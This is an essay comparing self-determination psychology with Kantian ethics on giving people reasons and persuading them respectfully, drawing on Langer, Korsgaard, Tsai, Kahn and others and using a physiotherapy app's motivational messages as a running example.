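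Another way to give people a reason they care about is to let them find it themselves. A teacher might ask students why a task could matter to them before suggesting anything. In laboratory studies of a mathematics task, Canning and Harackiewicz (2015) compared reasons that students thought of themselves to reasons the researchers supplied. Students with little confidence benefited especially from a combination of the two. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that the supplied reasons gave these students something to start from, since a student who cannot think of any reason may feel incompetent. Canning and Harackiewicz also found that reasons from daily life motivated less confident students more than reasons about future education and careers. Other researchers have given students a list of their peers' reasons and let them choose the ones that apply.

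For wrist exercises, these findings favour giving a reason that describes a concrete benefit to the user's health or independence, preferably one she has named herself. Message E, about opening jars and turning keys, fits much of that description.

### False reasons, empty reasons and excuses

Sansone and colleagues (1992) described a false health benefit to people copying random letters, and this changed how the participants approached the task. The experiment did not compare a true reason with a false one, so it does not show that truth makes no difference in general. Truth probably could not have mattered within a single laboratory session, because participants could not check the claim and a true version in the same words would have sounded the same to them. Any difference would have to come later, when a false promise failed to come true or someone discovered the deception. To test for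 that, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether they kept valuing the task and trusting the person who gave the reason.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested a reason that gave almost no information. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which they could already guess, and the rest heard that the experimenter was in a rush.

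| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and her colleagues concluded that when a request comes with a reason, people often respond to that familiar form without considering what the reason is. When the favour would take more of their time, the empty reason worked no better than none, apparently because people did consider it.

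Popular accounts often mention only the small request, where the groups were very small. Nine of 15 people agreed when given no reason, and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty one. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people paid attention to the content of a reason even for small favours. They were less willing to let someone go first if the reason was something that person could control, such as not wanting to wait.

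Langer's experiment did not test false reasons, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that any reason will do. The person asking did have to make copies, so the empty reason was true. The experiment also measured only compliance. Letting a stranger use a copier does not require accepting a new value or keeping up a behavior every day for six weeks, as a patient with a stiff wrist might have to. Researchers have since tested similarly empty explanations from software.

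*To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, examined explanations for decisions, such as why an employer has cut pay. People who received an explanation judged the decision fairer and responded to it better, and the benefit was greater when the decision had gone against them. Excuses worked better than justifications. In an excuse, the decision-maker admits that the decision was bad for the people affected but blames something outside her control. In a justification, she accepts responsibility and argues that the decision served a worthwhile goal.

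A rationale resembles a justification because it explains why something is worth doing. An excuse gives people no reason to value the decision, but it can still calm them by changing what they think of the person who made it. The meta-analysis shows that people's reaction to an explanation is a poor guide to whether it gives them a reason in favour of what they are asked to accept. It does not show that dishonest excuses work as well as honest ones, because it did not separate true excuses from invented ones.

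When a teacher tells students that the authorities impose the curriculum on teachers too, the explanation excuses the teacher but gives students no reason of their own to learn the material. Students may well think the teacher fairer and complain less. A researcher who measured only their complaints could then conclude that the explanation had worked, even if no student had come to see any point in the lesson.

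## What Kantian respect requires of a person who gives reasons

Kant wrote no rules for giving someone a reason, so his readers have to work out his view from passages about a loan, the nature of conviction, public speaking and the treatment of other people's mistakes. Modern Kantians have built on these passages to explain how one person may properly influence another. Four conditions for a respectful rationale follow, though Kant's own words support some of them better than others.

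### What the lender cannot do

Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that the victim of a false promise cannot "contain the end of this action in himself", meaning that he cannot have it as his own aim. A lender who believes he will be repaid can neither adopt nor reject the borrower's real end, which is to keep the money.

Korsgaard takes the word "cannot" literally. She argues that whether the lender would mind makes no difference, just as taking something its owner was about to give you is still theft. The borrower is at fault for leaving the lender no chance to decide. *What's Wrong With Lying?* compares this to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting for the candidate she preferred, which doesn't change the count but still deprives her of her vote.

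Korsgaard argues that nobody can accept a false promise knowing that it is false, so a lender who sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway has not accepted it. If he tells the borrower to forget the nonsense and take the money, he is making a gift. If he says nothing, he is only pretending to accept the promise. She turns this into a test. An agent treats another person as a mere means if what the agent is trying to do could not be what is really happening once that person knew about it and had the power to stop it. Assent therefore requires both knowledge, which deception takes away, and power, which coercion takes away.

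Message D, which falsely tells the app's user that wrist exercises halve her risk of another fracture, fails this test. The operator wants her to exercise for a benefit that does not exist, and the message cannot work once she knows it is false. The exercises are good for her, but that does not excuse the lie. On the Kantian view, she has the right to decide because it is her life, however little she knows about wrists. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might object to such lies because people usually know best what is good for them. That objection is weaker here, since the operator may well know more about wrists than the user does. Korsgaard would allow a lie for someone's own good only where she would also allow force, as with small children or severely incapacitated adults. She adds that disagreeing with a person's decision is no evidence that the person is incapacitated.

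### Conviction and persuasion

A speaker can also go wrong without lying. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes two ways of holding something to be true, conviction and persuasion. In conviction, a person's grounds are valid for anyone who has reason. In persuasion, the grounds lie only in her particular nature, and she mistakes them for facts about what she is judging.

Persuasion feels like conviction to the person who has it, so Kant proposes that she test her judgement by communicating it to other people and seeing whether its grounds have the same effect on them. If people who differ in other ways all agree, the most likely explanation is that they are responding to the same object. Kant does not think that agreement proves a judgement true, but disagreement can show that a ground had force only for the person who started with it. He adds that people may keep a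 persuasion for themselves if they are content with it, but should not try to make it hold for others.

A physiotherapist who recommends an exercise because she has read trials in which patients regained movement can share those grounds with a patient. If she recommends it only because a teacher she loved always did, she has no such grounds to give, and she ought to look for better evidence before she speaks. The patient may likewise come to believe in the exercise because of the trial results, or because the physiotherapist has a soothing voice. Kant regarded the second way of forming a belief as an error, and a speaker who relies on her voice deliberately leads someone else into it.

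Kant was writing about beliefs, though, and reasons for action vary between people in a way that truths do not. Regaining wrist movement matters more to a cellist than to someone who has always typed with one hand. But people with healthy wrists can still see why the exercises make sense for the cellist, so the judgement that she has a reason to do them passes the test. Applied to judgements of this kind, the test excludes less than it first seems to. Message B's line about letting the physiotherapist down could pass if the user had promised her they would do the exercises, because anyone can see that a promise gives some reason to act. Without a promise, the line works only by making the user feel guilty.

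### The orator and the person who is mistaken

Kant's harshest criticism of influence is his attack on oratory in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), where he ranks the fine arts and puts poetry first. He defines oratory as the art of persuasion. In his view, a poet promises only a play of ideas but gives the audience something more serious, while an orator promises serious business and conducts it as play. The orator wins people over "before they have weighed the matter", so their verdict is not free. In a footnote, Kant reports that he had an unpleasant feeling whenever he read the best speeches of Roman advocates, members of parliament or preachers. He writes that their art could "move men like machines" to a judgement that would lose all its weight on calm reflection.

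He objects to this art even when the cause is good. Kant argues that people should do what is right because it is right, and that an orator who gets them to do it in some other way damages their principles, whatever good comes of the action. But he accepts speaking well, and thinks a clear account with lively illustrations has enough influence without tricks. By that standard, the physiotherapy app may mention the cello or a stiff jar lid to help the user picture what she would gain. The empty reason that worked at the copying machine is closer to the tricks he objects to.

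The Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), concerns the opposite situation, in which the listener has already made a judgement and the speaker thinks it is wrong. Kant holds that people owe one another respect even in "the logical use" of their reason. Instead of calling a judgement absurd, the critic should suppose that it contains some truth and look for it. He should also uncover the illusion behind the mistake, which is the subjective ground that the other person took for an objective one. Explaining how she could have gone wrong lets her keep her respect for her own understanding. The first *Critique* describes persuasion in almost the same way, as mistaking a subjective ground for an objective one. A speaker who finds that someone is merely persuaded should therefore explain the illusion to her, and not replace it with a more convenient one.

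A user might tell the app that the exercises must be harmful because her wrist aches afterwards. Her reasoning is partly right, since pain is often a warning. A respectful reply would say so and explain which kinds of ache should worry her. Replying "No excuses!" might get her exercising sooner, but Kant has both a moral and a practical argument against that sort of reply. The practical one is that a critic who denies that someone has any understanding can hardly expect to make her understand her error.

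Formosa, in *Dignity and Respect*, distinguishes such duties from duties not to lie or steal. A thief usually wants money, and any disrespect he expresses is incidental, whereas the main purpose of contempt and flattery is to express an attitude. The duty does not depend on whether the other person has reasoned well. Korsgaard says that people should treat one another as using their reason, and as far as possible as using it well, because each has a right to that treatment and cannot forfeit it.

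### Modern accounts of addressing someone

Korsgaard concludes from these texts that any attempt to control what another person does, except by appealing to her reason, treats her as a mere means. Korsgaard includes tidying up an anecdote, withholding a detail, or placing a certain emphasis to secure the desired reaction. She also thinks that appealing to reason limits the speaker's responsibility. Once he has honestly told someone the facts and asked for her help, the decision and the responsibility for it are hers. On this view, an operator who has sent message C has not failed if the user skips her exercises.

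In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) again compares force to depriving someone of a vote, and coercion and deception to tampering with the ballot. She explains the comparison by distinguishing two ways to value the power of rational choice. A person might value it as a property, as she values her intelligence, and so protect and develop it. Or she might regard it as a standing, like citizenship, which gives whoever has it the right to take part in decisions. Someone who valued it only as a property could keep others healthy and well informed and still overrule them, but respect for their standing rules this out.

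Onora O'Neill, another leading Kantian, looks at the principle behind an action, which Kant called its maxim. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* quotes her definition of using another as a mere means, which is acting on a maxim "that the other cannot also adopt". When someone gives a rationale, this test applies to the policy that produced the sentence rather than to the sentence itself. A user who wants help with her motivation could adopt the policy behind message E, which is to send whichever true reason works best, but she could not share a policy of keeping her from learning about the operator's payments if it worked only because she didn't know about them.

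Stephen Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) is about what a person presupposes in making a claim on someone else. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains his argument through an officer who gives a soldier an order. If the officer expects the soldier to treat the order as a reason, he assumes that he has the authority to give it and that the soldier can recognise its force and impose it on himself, rather than obey out of fear of punishment. The officer is therefore addressing a person who happens to be a soldier, and can properly give only orders that both of them can see as reasonable.

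Darwall's argument applies more directly to a request than to the rationale that accompanies it, because a rationale is not quite a claim of this kind. In his best-known example, a man is standing on a woman's foot. She can point out that it hurts, which gives him a reason to move that anyone might notice. Or she can demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that depends on her authority over her own foot. Message C resembles the remark about pain, because it points to a benefit and does not rely on authority. Message A, the bare instruction, resembles the demand, and it is unclear what authority an app has to make it. The argument still explains why a speaker who wants someone to act on a reason, and not out of fear, has to regard that person as able to accept the reason freely.

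Hill (1994), in *Respect for Humanity*, adds that a speaker can fail in respect by giving up on the other person. He was writing about racial, sexual and cultural conflict, where he feared that mutual contempt was replacing open hostility. He observes that even furious argument leaves room for conversation to resume, while silent contempt signals that it is over. A speaker who offers a moral argument presumes that the listener is still "one who can be reached". On a smaller scale, an operator may decide that users will never respond to medical reasons, and from then on send them whatever gets them moving. The operator has then stopped trying to reach them, even if no user feels insulted.

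### Four conditions for a respectful rationale

Together these texts suggest that a rationale respects the listener only if it meets the following conditions. Neither Kant nor any of the modern writers sets them out as a list.

| Condition | Support in Kant | What depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes the reason | The false promise and the prohibition on lying | That false facts wrong the listener in the same way as false promises |
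| The reason bears on the choice | The account of persuasion and the attack on oratory | That a standard for beliefs also applies to reasons for action |
| The speaker could disclose her purpose without defeating it | The lender's inability to share the borrower's end | That this covers true statements with an undisclosed motive |
| The listener can answer and refuse | The duty to look for truth in mistakes, and a remark about citizens and their veto | That the speaker must provide an actual opportunity |

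Belief has the firmest support, although the texts treat lying differently. In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. The wrong to the listener comes from the *Groundwork*, where the borrower lies about his own intentions, whereas Message D misstates a medical fact. Korsgaard can condemn both, because in both cases the listener does not know what is going on. The condition requires the speaker to be honest but not necessarily right. A physiotherapist who repeats a finding that later research overturns has not lied. But if she never had any grounds for it, she has ignored Kant's warning against spreading a persuasion.

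Relevance is more a matter of interpretation, because Kant's test concerns what people may assert, while a rationale concerns what someone should do. His attack on oratory helps connect the two, since a jury or a congregation has to decide something. It also shows why a rationale must be relevant as well as true. A speaker could win a listener over with true remarks about how many people admire her willpower without giving her any information about her wrist.

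Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) also supports the condition about purpose. Writing about politics and law, Kant asks whether people could announce their intentions in advance without defeating them. Korsgaard applies this test to private life and finds that a policy can be public while the person it affects is unaware of what is happening. Anyone could announce a policy of lying to murderers who come asking for their victims, and the lie would still work, because each murderer would assume that the person answering the door did not know he was a murderer. Similarly, terms of service could state that an app's operator earns money from every completed session, and a user reading message E might still not know this.

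A good purpose does not remove the need for openness. Korsgaard considers a philanthropist who wants to give money to people who meet certain criteria and finds them by pretending to conduct a survey. She calls this underhanded, even though the people he deceives may end up richer. Kant's texts do not settle whether a speaker must state her purpose or only be able to state it, but a rule that every speaker must announce every motive would make ordinary conversation impossible. Korsgaard's test at least identifies the clear failures. For example, if message E would stop working once users learned about the payments, the operator is relying on their ignorance.

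To support the freedom to answer and refuse, Korsgaard quotes a passage from the first *Critique* in which Kant says that reason has "no dictatorial authority" and that its verdict is the agreement of free citizens, each of whom may express objections or even a veto. Kant was defending free criticism in philosophy, so applying the passage to a request between two people is an interpretation, but Korsgaard makes it without hesitation. She also defends a broad right to refuse. She describes a doctor who told a patient that he was probably going to die, learned that the patient had then killed himself, and resolved to stop telling patients such things. Without separate evidence that the patient was unable to decide for himself, she thinks the doctor should have accepted that the decision was the patient's to make.

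Message C lets the user refuse but gives her no way to answer. A printed leaflet has the same limitation, and it would be strange to call every leaflet disrespectful. More plausibly, respect requires a speaker to give reasons that someone could dispute, and to reconsider them if an objection reaches her. The lack of a way to reply is harder to excuse when the speaker could easily provide one.

### The dispute about consent

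Korsgaard and O'Neill both explain "merely as a means" by asking what the other person could agree to. Other Kantians find this too weak or too broad. Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's test does not cover a surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs. An extreme altruist could consent to that, so the nature of the act doesn't make consent impossible, even when the actual victim would refuse. O'Neill's test is too broad because it covers a passer-by who lets someone drown. He acts on a maxim the drowning person cannot accept, but he isn't using that person for anything.

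Kleingeld proposes that a person uses another merely as a means unless, as a matter of moral principle, she makes the use conditional on the other's genuine actual consent. In Kleingeld's example, a genocidal dictator selects victims for dangerous medical experiments, and one victim agrees because he thinks the results will save many lives. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because she would have used him without his consent. Consent is genuine only if the person knows, among other things, which end he is to serve. For message E, this is stricter than Korsgaard's test. If the operator is using the user to earn its payments, the user has to know about the payments, whether or not knowing would put her off.

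In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn rejects every version of the consent reading. One of his arguments is that people can consent to being used merely as a means. Kant condemns servility, and a servile person may consent to almost anything. Kant also thought that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both are willing. Readers may well reject this view of sex, but Kahn's point is that Kant could not have held it and also thought that consent was enough to prevent someone from being used merely as a means.

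Some philosophers reply that a servile person's consent is irrational, and that only rational consent counts. Kahn answers that this is circular. For Kant, the Formula of Humanity is itself a standard of rational action, so we must know what the formula requires before we can explain it by what people could rationally accept.

Kahn also disputes the translation of *einstimmen*, the verb in the passage about the lender. English versions give it as "agree", "assent" or "consent", but he thinks "align" or "attune" would be closer. Of 20 other passages in which Kant uses the word or a relative of it, Kahn finds that 16 would be strained or make no sense if it meant consent. In one, Kant writes that a person's opinion of his own worth comes to nothing without *Einstimmung* with the moral law, and a law cannot give or receive consent. This is good evidence against assuming that the word means consent.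 It is weaker evidence about the lender, because the remaining passages include one about a people accepting a public law and one about citizens dissolving their society, which, like a loan, are things people agree to do together.

Kahn would not replace consent with another test. He argues that whether an action uses someone merely as a means depends on the action's meaning, which must be judged in light of the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. In his view, consent may help to explain a particular case, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. He adds that Kant derives duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* directly from the Formula of Humanity, without a consent condition.

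Kleingeld wrote before Kahn, but her article contains material for a reply. Kant reportedly told his students that a servant "must also will it" if the employer is to treat him as an end, and the *Metaphysics of Morals* requires a contract before one person may use another's labour. On servility, Kleingeld separates how a person may use others from how she may use herself. A man who agrees to grovel violates a duty to himself, but this does not show that his consent is irrelevant to what others may do to him. Given her evidence, consent very likely played a part in Kant's thinking, but Kahn's evidence makes it hard to believe that the prohibition concerns consent alone.

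The four conditions remain relevant either way, but their status differs. On a consent reading, they describe what a listener needs in order to agree to what the speaker is doing. If Kahn is right, they are considerations for a person of good judgement to weigh, and a speaker could give a rationale that meets all of them and still use the listener. Either way, the fact that a user once ticked a box agreeing to motivational messages would settle little.

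### Buss on manipulation and seduction

Sarah Buss accepts that manipulation can be wrong but doubts the usual Kantian explanation. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), she argues that manipulation and deception need not prevent people from governing themselves. Someone who is deceived still considers the situation as it appears to her and makes up her own mind. Everyone acts on incomplete information and under influences they did not choose, yet people usually still think they run their own lives. Buss also denies that people who value their autonomy would always reject such influence. Lovers charm each other, hide some of their feelings and encourage flattering illusions, and many people would not want romance without any of this.

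A Kantian can answer the argument about self-government with Korsgaard's comparison to voting. Someone whose vote is stolen is still capable of voting. The lender likewise reasons well from what the borrower has told him, and the borrower is counting on that. The Kantian can therefore grant that the lender's capacities are intact and still say that the borrower has taken a decision that was the lender's to make. This answer succeeds, but only by treating autonomy as a right that people hold against one another. A Kantian who says that deception damages the victim's ability to choose cannot give this answer to Buss.

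Seduction is a harder case. Korsgaard admits that every argument comes in some form of presentation, and that nobody can address an admirer without benefiting from the admiration. She finds in Plato the question of whether a person may use sex appeal to draw someone's attention to reasons rather than away from them. This would permit a good deal of charm, but not the illusions that Buss describes, and Korsgaard doubts that people can agree to these in advance. A patient who asks her doctor not to tell her if she is dying is asking to remain uninformed. If she asked the doctor to lie, she could no longer trust the answers. Kantians must therefore either condemn some of what people enjoy in romance or accept that their ideal of frankness does not apply everywhere.

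A patient with a stiff wrist has less reason to welcome illusions about her treatment than people have to welcome illusions in courtship. But a physiotherapist whose patients adore her cannot switch off her charm before she explains an exercise. On Korsgaard's view, she may let her charm attract their attention, as long as they then attend to the exercise and what it does for the wrist.

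## How offering good reasons can still be disrespectful

A reason can offend the listener even when it is true, relevant and easy to refuse, and the speaker is open about her purpose. The philosopher George Tsai thinks the listener is sometimes right to take offence. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), he argues that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with her choices for her own good. He disputes the common assumption that, while hiding a friend's cigarettes is paternalistic, giving her good reasons to quit is respectful because she can weigh them and decide for herself.

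### A father's advice about law school

In Tsai's main example, several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes have just accepted a young woman called Claire. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law. He doubts that she can think through everything that matters, and he is not open to changing his mind. That evening, a month before she has to decide, he shows her income statistics, job placement data, the labour market outlook and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He tells her plainly what he is trying to achieve.

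Tsai's argument starts from what people resent about paternalism. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, a later chapter, names two things: the paternalist shows that he distrusts someone's ability to look after her own interests, and he intrudes on something that is hers to control. The next step is that a person can do both of these by giving reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient to make rational persuasion paternalistic:

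- The speaker acts from distrust of the listener's ability to gather and weigh evidence on her own in a way that serves her well-being.
- The speaker conveys this distrust, directly or indirectly.
- The speaker intrudes on the listener's deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be fully her own.

Peter meets the first condition because he worries about how Claire will decide as well as what she will choose. He meets the second because he looks up salaries for her on the first evening, when she has a month to do it herself, and so suggests that she won't or can't.

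The third condition is the least obvious, since Peter takes no option away from Claire. Tsai argues that someone who presses a reason on a listener adds his own force to the force of the reason itself. Claire has to think about her father's opinion as well as about law and philosophy, before she has had a chance to work out what she wants from either. A philosophy teacher may at first keep her view of an idea to herself so that her students can consider the idea without that pressure.

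McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a doctor who is enthusiastic about a device for a patient's chronic condition and spends a long time explaining its advantages. The doctor does not have the condition, so he can say little about how inconvenient the device would be to live with. He also decides which treatments the patient can get. McKenna accepts that the patient might be perfectly rational to agree, but thinks the doctor has still disrespected the patient's autonomy. The example is less clear-cut than Tsai's, because the patient hears mostly one side of the case. But it shows how much pressure a speaker's position can add to an argument.

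Changing the details of Tsai's example helps to show what makes Peter's behavior disrespectful. Suppose that Peter has the same doubts but keeps them to himself, and answers Claire's questions when she comes to him three weeks later. He still underestimates her, but he has not intruded. Now suppose that an aunt who loves being a lawyer sends Claire the same statistics on the first evening out of excitement. She may distract Claire, but she doesn't imply that Claire is a poor judge. The problem in the original case is therefore mainly the timing, which both reveals Peter's distrust and causes the intrusion, although the same timing without the distrust would only be clumsy.

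Tsai suggests softening the message with hedges and prefaces that acknowledge that the decision belongs to the listener. But a speaker can also use them to hide distrust that he has no intention of giving up. The operator of the physiotherapy app could write "Whether you do them today is up to you" while believing that users cannot be trusted to decide anything. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, objects that theories on which an action is paternalistic because it expresses an insult make secret paternalism impossible. Tsai avoids this objection because he offers his three conditions only as sufficient, so distrust that nobody notices could still be wrong for a reason they do not cover.

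### Does the example really involve rational persuasion?

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful and disputes only Tsai's explanation of why. Davis takes Tsai to hold that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the listener's life. Davis thinks it is wrong because it goes against the listener's will.

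The two explanations can lead to different verdicts. If Claire had asked her father, Peter, that evening for everything he could find about legal careers, he would not be acting against her will by sharing it, even if he privately doubted her judgement. If she had asked him not to raise the subject until next week, giving her a single article would go against her will, even if he had complete faith in her. Davis's explanation handles the second case better, because Peter's faith in Claire does not entitle him to ignore her request. But offering unwelcome reasons is sometimes acceptable. A smoker may not want to hear about her lungs, but her doctor usually does nothing wrong by raising the subject once. So the listener's will does not settle every case, and the speaker's role seems to matter too.

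Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, makes two claims against Tsai. The first is that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her knowledge or understanding. This fits Tsai's complaint about intrusion well, since Peter disrupts Claire's own investigation, but it fits Peter's motive less well, because he wants her to have a better career and not just better beliefs.

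Seeing the problem as one about inquiry also helps explain why more information is not always welcome. In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) argues that whether a person would do better to gather evidence or to think at a given moment depends partly on her interests and temperament. Even if all of Peter's statistics are useful to Claire, he may offer them when she needs to think.

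Bondy also claims that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, it cannot show that ideal persuasion is ever paternalistic. The most obvious shortcoming is that Peter is closed-minded. He expects Claire to respond to his reasons but will not respond to hers, and Galley considers this a large part of what is wrong with his behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what counts as rational persuasion. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) say that one person rationally persuades another if she gets him to adopt an attitude only by giving him reasons for it, he adopts it because he recognises those reasons, and she intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that count in favour of the attitude. The definition does not require the speaker to be open to persuasion herself, so if Claire chose law because of the salary figures,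 Peter would have rationally persuaded her.

Bondy could use a more demanding ideal, but the more virtues it includes, the less surprising it is that persuasion that meets it is respectful. The ideal would also do little to help someone with accurate statistics decide whether to send them. Making Peter open-minded would not make his conduct respectful either. He would listen to Claire's reply, but he would still have started the conversation on the first evening, without being asked, because he doubted her ability.

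### When saying nothing is the insult

Galley argues that staying silent, as someone who shares Tsai's worry might, can also be paternalistic. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops for coffee. His waitress, Rebecca, is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready for his lecture, but he says nothing because he thinks she is incapable of following it.

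Galley thinks David has put his own judgement of Rebecca's competence in place of hers. Galley builds on an example from Seana Shiffrin, in which a woman refuses to help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on help too much. She engages his judgement if she explains this and persuades him to do the work himself, but if she just refuses, she acts on her own judgement about a matter that was his to decide.

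Galley treats the obligation to argue with others as only a presumption. It covers moral and political matters, and it forbids silence only when distrust is the reason for it. David may stay quiet because he would rather drink his coffee, but he may not dismiss Rebecca as incapable of understanding the subject. Galley says he should assume instead that she has made an error, such as relying on poor sources.

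Galley replies to Tsai that all persuasion involves some distrust and some trust. There would be no point in David giving Rebecca reasons if he fully trusted her conclusions, but he also has to expect her to respond to reasons. A family that confronts a relative about his drinking doubts his will to stop but trusts him to see that he should. Galley therefore treats Tsai's three conditions as matters of degree, and holds that David could meet all of them without doing anything objectionable.

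Tsai has a good answer, which is that David would not meet the first condition. That condition concerns distrust of a person's ability to gather and weigh evidence, and David could think Rebecca has misjudged one question without doubting her ability. Galley's own distinction between error and incapacity explains the difference. Peter and David then make the same mistake about another person, which one acts on by talking and the other by keeping quiet.

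Even if David thought well of Rebecca, he would have to consider that she is at work and he is her customer, so she cannot easily walk away from a lecture on immunology.

### Beliefs that people have reasons to keep

Colin Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* argues that, even without distrust, there is a presumption against trying to change someone's political beliefs, although other considerations can defeat it. The argument assumes that people keep many of these beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their families and friends, and take pride in them as evidence that they reason well.

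On these assumptions, Marshall thinks a persuader has three options, each with a moral drawback. She can ignore what the belief does for the other person, which is insensitive, because he might lose his friends if he gave it up. She can point out that he holds it mainly to fit in, which insults him as a reasoner. Or she can shape her message around his personal reasons without telling him, which is manipulative.

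The strength of the argument depends on how often people keep beliefs for personal reasons. Marshall cites a large replication study that found a robust effect of social identity on how well people evaluate evidence, but leaves open what proportion of political beliefs people keep for such reasons. Few friendships can depend on a view about wrist exercises, but people are more likely to have personal reasons for some other health beliefs. Marshall mentions a person who is proud of looking after herself with a herbal supplement that does nothing. If the supplement is harmless, telling her that she fell for deceptive marketing would be needlessly rude. A physiotherapist whose patient took the supplement instead of doing her exercises would have a much better reason to speak up.

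Marshall also describes two ways to defeat the presumption. Fully informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether. A good outcome can only outweigh it, so the persuader may still owe an apology. But consent is often less informed than it looks, because people who invite an argument may not realise how much they could lose by it.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Mitchell and Douglas apply the idea of standing, which philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with blame, to offering reasons. A habitual liar lacks the standing to blame a friend for lying, even if the friend deserves it. Similarly, someone with excellent reasons may lack the standing to offer them.

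Their example is Bertha, who has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance who has heard about this, has a strong opinion and arguments that Bertha would probably find convincing, but Bertha has not asked for them. If Alice offers them immediately, she takes away some of Bertha's control over when and how she thinks about the question. Bertha might also make a choice that she would have rejected if she had first thought about it by herself.

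Alice can also offer her reasons too late. Once Bertha has made a firm decision and booked an appointment or told her partner, new arguments may only make her anxious. Mitchell and Douglas think that late advice is even more disrespectful than early advice, because it suggests that Bertha has already chosen badly rather than that she probably will. A close friend has more latitude, because she is more likely to know what Bertha values and to have Bertha's interests at heart. Tsai likewise thinks that shared history and mutual trust can make it acceptable to intervene in ways that would be wrong for a stranger.

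A strong enough reason can outweigh these wrongs. If a regulator withdraws a drug, a pharmacist should tell a patient who has already decided to take it, however late it is.

Mitchell and Douglas argue that the internet makes wrongful persuasion more likely, more serious or more widespread. They point to how much material is online, how many people the internet connects, how fast it is, how precisely a speaker can reach an audience, and how uninhibited users are. A stranger can now send Bertha arguments minutes after she posts news that Alice might once have heard weeks later. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, a published reply, describes someone choosing between two camps that disagree about diet and both offer scientific arguments. Since she cannot judge which arguments are stronger, she may side with whichever camp reaches her first. A speaker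 who hurries to be first may then be relying more on timing than on the strength of his reasons.

Despite these disputes, three questions still matter for anyone who gives advice, namely whether the listener asked, whether she has had time to think, and whether she already knows what she would be told. The philosophers disagree about why the first two matter, but most of their explanations favor giving advice after she has asked for it and had time to think. If she asked, it is much harder to say that the advice goes against her will or intrudes on her decision. Time to think lets her form her own view before she has to deal with someone else's.

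The user of the physiotherapy app asked for something by installing it, but perhaps only for a plan and a reminder. Whether to exercise this evening is also a much smaller decision than whether to have a child, so an unwanted reason intrudes less. But the personal tone of the messages makes them more insulting. Tsai observes that an official who says Americans should save more money offends people less than an in-law who tells one of them the same thing. By the same logic, a clinic poster about wrist exercises would be less insulting than a message to one user about the session she missed.

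These philosophers give less attention to the third question, although Tsai's account extends naturally to it. Repeating a reason that the listener already knows implies that she has forgotten it or has not given it proper weight. Tsai distinguishes distrust of a person's judgement from distrust of her will. After two weeks, a user who skips her exercises almost certainly knows that they restore movement, but she lacks the will to do them after a long day. A plain reminder at seven o'clock addresses that difficulty, and she may have set it herself because she doubts her own willpower. Explaining again what the exercises are for treats her as though she had not understood the first explanation.

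Self-determination researchers give similar advice because they suspect that familiar reasons irritate people, though this is untested. The ethical objection depends on what the repetition conveys, not on whether it irritates. A repeated explanation could be condescending even to a patient who found it motivating, but a patient who asks to hear the reason again has no grounds to feel insulted.

An experiment could compare people who hear a new reason with people who hear a reason they have just stated. Irritation alone would not show that the second group felt disrespected, because repetition can also be boring. The researchers would also have to ask whether people thought the speaker assumed they didn't know the reason.

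## Where the psychological and the Kantian standards agree and disagree

A self-determination theorist and a Kantian would both tell a speaker to explain a request, avoid bullying and let the listener make up her own mind. They disagree about messages that only seem to do these things, and about honest messages that motivate nobody.

### Seven features of a request

| Feature | What self-determination theorists look for | What Kantians look for |
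|---|---|---|
| Truth of the reason | The listener believes it | The speaker believes it and has grounds for it |
| Relevance | It serves goals the listener already has | It bears on the decision she has to make |
| Wording | No pressure, including words such as "must" | No threats or guilt in place of reasons |
| Her feelings | The speaker acknowledges that the task may be dull | The speaker takes her judgement seriously, with or without sympathy |
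| Freedom to refuse | She feels free to refuse | She is free to refuse |
| The speaker's purpose | It strikes her as helpful | The speaker could reveal it without defeating it |
| Her chance to reply | The speaker hears her view first, so that the reason fits it | The speaker would reconsider if she raised a good objection |

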